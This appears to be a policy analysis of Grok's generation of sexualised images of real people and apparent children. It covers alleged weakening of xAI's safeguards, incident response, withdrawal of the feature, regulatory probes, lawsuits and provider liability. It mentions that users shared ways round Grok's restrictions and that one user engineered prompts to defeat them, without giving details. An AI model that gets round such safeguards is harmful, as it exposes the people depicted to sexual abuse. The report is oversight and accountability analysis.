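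Considerable evidence suggests that Grok's permissiveness was deliberate, much of it from anonymous former employees. The Post's sources said X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. According to The Independent's summary of the same investigation, xAI allegedly weakened its safeguards against sexual material because Musk wanted to make Grok more popular. A former employee quoted by The Decoder said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk said some recent departures from xAI were part of a restructuring to work faster.

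Some of the evidence does not depend on former employees, who may exaggerate if they left unhappily. xAI advertised a mode for adult content, and Musk promoted the image generator with sexualised pictures. This shows that xAI decided to allow sexual images in general, but it does not prove that anyone there wanted Grok to undress real people, which the company's own policy forbade. More likely, xAI accepted a foreseeable risk to offer a less restricted product, employed too few people to control it, and then fixed the part of the service that was attracting the most attention.

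## Acting on a failed test: correction, enforcement and liability

Suppose a test of a photo editor produces 12 forbidden images from 60 plain requests. The testers have the evidence, but only the provider can change the product, and users can keep making such images until it does.

### From the failure to the repair

Both sides should first preserve what they lawfully can. The testers keep their log, scoring rules and lawful outputs, and can give a lawyer a dated hash of the files to prove later that they altered nothing. The provider has more to save, including the requests, the filters' decisions, the model version and the system instructions, all of which a hurried repair can overwrite. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of the year, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X*. The order expires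 within weeks and the investigation is still open, so the Commission will presumably want to extend the order.

The testers then tell the provider when the failures happened, how many there were, and which part of the product and type of account they used. They send the prompts privately. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days before they publish a flaw, which is far too long when anyone can cause the failure by typing an ordinary sentence. Ofcom (2026) moved faster over Grok, contacting X on Monday 5 January, demanding an explanation by Friday and opening an investigation the following Monday.

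A regulator needs to know about the failure if the provider does not act or the public is already exposed to it. A complaint to Ofcom will not get an image taken down, because Ofcom judges a platform's systems and does not order the removal of particular posts. In the EU, people can complain to their country's Digital Services Coordinator, as IT-Online notes. The police need to be told when the logs suggest that a user is abusing a child, threatening someone or preparing an attack.

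The provider restricts the feature while engineers look for the cause, and the engineers have to check every surface that uses the same model or filters. People who did not write the fix should then retest the feature with the original requests, new variants and harmless controls, against a pass mark chosen beforehand. The provider can restore private surfaces first and those that publish automatically last.

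Fixing the generator does not remove the images it has already produced, so the provider has to find and delete those it still stores, including copies in public galleries. It should also check whether any have entered its training data. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that xAI trains Grok on the chatbot's own abusive outputs. No reported court finding confirms this, but the same could happen at any company that trains on user activity.

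The people in the pictures also need help, and many do not know the pictures exist. When a user edits a photograph from someone else's post, the platform knows which account posted the original. It can tell the account's owner what happened and what it has removed, without attaching the image. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) directs under-18s to the Report Remove service and adults to the Revenge Porn Helpline.

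### When to withdraw the feature

Suppose 2,000 people a day ask the editor to undress someone, 20 per cent of them succeed, and the repair will take ten days. Leaving the editor on would produce another 4,000 images. Switching off edits to photographs of people would prevent nearly all of them. Other users would have to wait ten days or use another program to remove a stranger from a holiday picture, but that inconvenience is easier to remedy than the harm to a person undressed in an image.

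Withdrawing a feature is proportionate when plain requests produce criminal output and no narrower restriction has passed a test. The provider can often disable one function or surface instead of the whole product. If an expert needs hours of rewording to get a picture that breaks the platform's rules but not the law, blocking that technique and watching for variants is probably enough. For sexual images of children, one confirmed case of an ordinary request producing such an image should be enough to justify switching off the function that produced it.

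X had strong reason to withdraw Grok's photo editor in early January. Based on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates, Grok posted an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day, including about 2,100 that appeared to depict children. X warned users on 3 January but did not limit the feature to subscribers until 9 January. At the average rate, Grok would have posted another 1.6 million sexualised images in those six days, including nearly 13,000 that appeared to depict children. Many would have been lawful, and the daily numbers varied. But the photo editor was less than two weeks old, so few people can have depended on it, and X could have switched it off while it looked for a better solution.

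### What the authorities have done about Grok

No authority in this table had announced a final decision against X or xAI over Grok's sexualised images by early December 2026, as far as published reports show.

| Authority | Main step in January or February 2026 | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Narrowed the case on 14 October; still gathering evidence |
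| European Commission | Opened proceedings against X on 26 January | No findings announced |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February | No later step reported |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's office on 3 February | Handed the case to investigating judges in May |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok in January | Restored access within weeks |

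Ofcom has published the most about its case. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. The audit period overlaps with that of the Delft study by Fontana and colleagues, which could not count refusals. The audit could provide that count if Ofcom's researchers sent requests and recorded the refusals.

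In October, Ofcom decided to concentrate on X's duties concerning illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful but legal material, without making findings on them (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). The investigation still covers CSAM and intimate image abuse. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can reply before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

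Ofcom had no quick way to make X switch the feature off. It can ask a court to make internet providers block a site or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw, but only while a breach continues. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director of online safety, told a House of Lords committee that even an interim order needs similar evidence to a full one. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom require a company to act in urgent cases before an investigation ends. Ofcom could perhaps have used such a power to suspend photo editing on X in the first week of January. A regulator with this power could suspend a lawful tool by mistake, and Griffiths accepted that the power would need limits.

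The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and whether it submitted a special risk report beforehand. Its proceedings prevent national regulators in the EU from enforcing the DSA over the same suspected breaches, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, three months before the photo editor appeared, so X had some warning of its interest.

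The Commission's earlier cases suggest a long wait. It opened proceedings against X over other matters in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows that a case about scam advertisements took from April 2024 to 3 December 2026 to reach preliminary findings. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028. In the Meta case, the Commission objected that the company had not properly assessed particular tactics used by scammers, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures. It would probably make a similar argument against X, whose annual reports did not assess Grok at all.

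The Commission can act faster by imposing interim measures during the investigation, according to BABL AI's *EU Opens New Investigation into X Over Grok Deepfake Scandal*, though it does not appear to have done so over Grok. Vergnolle says that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less, and questions whether new bans are a better answer than vigorous use of existing law. The lack of a decision after ten months supports her concern about enforcement. However, the new ban in the AI Act covers Grok's separate app and website, which the DSA probably does not, so better enforcement of the DSA would not have been enough.

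In France, police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency, in a criminal investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content as well as images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the prosecutor then asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. In French law, that status requires serious or consistent evidence, but it is not a conviction and does not always lead to a trial.

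### Civil claims against xAI

AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies under their states' consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. The defendants include SpaceX, X and xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok. It cites Grok's published system instructions, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. It also says that users openly shared ways round the restrictions and that the companies failed to act promptly. This evidence concerns choices the companies made before any particular user typed a request.

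Virginia overstates its case when it argues that most other major developers designed their products so that people could not use them to produce sexualised images. WIRED got bikini edits from both Gemini and ChatGPT with plain requests in December 2025. A stronger argument would be that rivals refused the requests Reuters sent in January, in which Reuters also said that the person had not consented.

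Virginia also says that X misled consumers in January about its new restrictions, because people could still make the images in the separate app and on the website. X can reply that its promise covered only Grok on X, but a statement can be literally true and still mislead an ordinary consumer, and several news reports also left out that limit. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $2.5 million for a thousand violations, a small sum for these companies, and $2.5 billion for a million.

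Both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations, which shows that an outside test can be the basis of a lawsuit. To win, the states will probably also need the companies' own records.

People shown in the images have brought separate claims. A group of women is suing xAI in federal court in California over sexual deepfakes of them. In July a judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September a judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither ruling decided whether xAI is liable, but victims are more likely to sue if they can do so anonymously. The abuse survivor who alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive outputs is also suing in California, on behalf of a proposed class.

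In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Users had prompted Grok to make images of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. She says one video showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Asato has also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against further manipulated images of her.

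Such an order would be difficult to write. To recognise Asato in any photograph, xAI would probably need to store a description of her face, which is sensitive personal data. No filter is perfect, so the court would also have to decide whether a single image that got past the filter breached the order or whether xAI only had to keep failures below a stated rate. An order for one person would leave everyone else unprotected unless xAI chose to extend the protection to all real people, which would be simpler and would not require face recognition.

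### xAI's claims against users

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms of service. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI accuses him of engineering prompts to defeat its safeguards and is seeking damages and a permanent court order against him. By late November, xAI had brought at least three such suits.

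The headline of Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out the awkwardness of xAI's position. xAI can consistently sue someone who abused its product while defending the product's design. But to win, it has to show that Grok made the material, which a claimant in another case could cite as evidence that the safeguards failed. The suit also concerns a contract between xAI and its user, so any damages would go to xAI and not to a child shown in the images.

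### The user's wrong and the provider's design

The first argument for blaming the user is intent. The user chooses the victim, asks for the image and often decides where to send it, while the company knows nothing about the person in the picture. The same editor produces millions of harmless images, and the makers of cameras and photo-editing software are not normally held responsible for what customers do with them. If companies had to pay for every misuse, they would block more lawful edits, and swimwear retailers already complain about Google's filters. xAI takes this side, saying that individuals who try to make such material should face prosecution.

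Unlike a camera, an AI editor can undress someone. The user supplies a sentence and perhaps a photograph, and the company's system produces the naked body. The company also chose the training data, the filters, the price and whether the result appears in public. It can stop thousands of users with one change, while lawsuits proceed one user at a time. The Delft sample alone contained 839 users with at least one confirmed case in 37 days, although not all of those images were necessarily illegal.

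The user and the provider can both be responsible for the same image, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributed. A user who spends hours defeating a well-tested safeguard bears most of the blame, but the provider bears much more of it if one plain sentence is enough to produce the image, although the user is no less guilty. In Mindgard's test of ChatGPT, a prompt that did not directly ask for sexual violence still produced images hinting at it. An ordinary user who got such a result by accident would have done nothing wrong, so only the provider could be at fault.

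US platform immunity also depends on whether the service helped to create the content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", defined as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. X therefore has a strong defence to most civil claims when a user uploads a deepfake made elsewhere. The defence is much weaker when Grok makes the image, because xAI probably helped to create it. xAI could still argue that the user supplied the unlawful part by asking for it, but that argument is more plausible when a chatbot repeats a user's words than when it invents what someone looks like without clothes.

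The immunity also does not bar federal criminal prosecutions. A consumer protection suit can avoid much of it by challenging what a company said about its safeguards, which may be one reason Virginia gives the January announcement so much attention.

In many US states, a claimant in a product liability case about design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Tests in which rival products refused the same requests are good evidence of that. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap because the claim concerned the company's own design. In 2025 a judge in Florida also let design claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but the parties settled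 before a final ruling.

Traditional product liability fits fake nudes less well, because the injury is usually humiliation or distress rather than physical harm. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a company could not avoid liability by blaming the user. But the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. Data protection and privacy claims like Asato's may therefore suit more victims.

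A private user is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the EU's distinction between the two does not settle the dispute either. The distinction could cause trouble where a platform installs another company's chatbot and the two companies blame each other. It causes less trouble in Grok's case because X and xAI belong to the same corporate group.

### What enforcement has changed

The largest known improvement came in the first two weeks of January, when Grok's public replies began to show far fewer people in minimal attire. Regulators probably contributed. X introduced the paywall on 9 January, the deadline Ofcom had set for X's explanation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok over the next two days. But X also faced fury from victims, politicians and journalists that week, and nobody outside the company can tell which source of pressure mattered most.

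The clearest change that followed directly from a regulator's work concerned access to pornographic posts on X. Ofcom found that accounts that had not proved their age could open these posts in certain circumstances, and X fixed the fault immediately when told. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) describes the October update as disclosing new restrictions on Grok, but this fix is the only system change it reports. X has also begun to review reports of suspected hate and terrorist content faster, under commitments it gave Ofcom in May. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that those commitments are separate from the Grok investigation.

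The abuse continued while investigations were open. The Delft team collected its 1,526 confirmed cases while Ofcom, the Commission and French prosecutors were examining X. In June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes on Grok's website. They disappeared after the magazine's report, and there is no sign that a regulator ordered their removal. None of the published enforcement steps includes a retest of Grok's separate app or website, so there is little evidence on whether xAI has fixed them.

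Enforcement may have changed SpaceX's financial calculations more than it has changed Grok. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. That gives managers a reason to pay for better safeguards, but users and victims benefit only if the company builds them.
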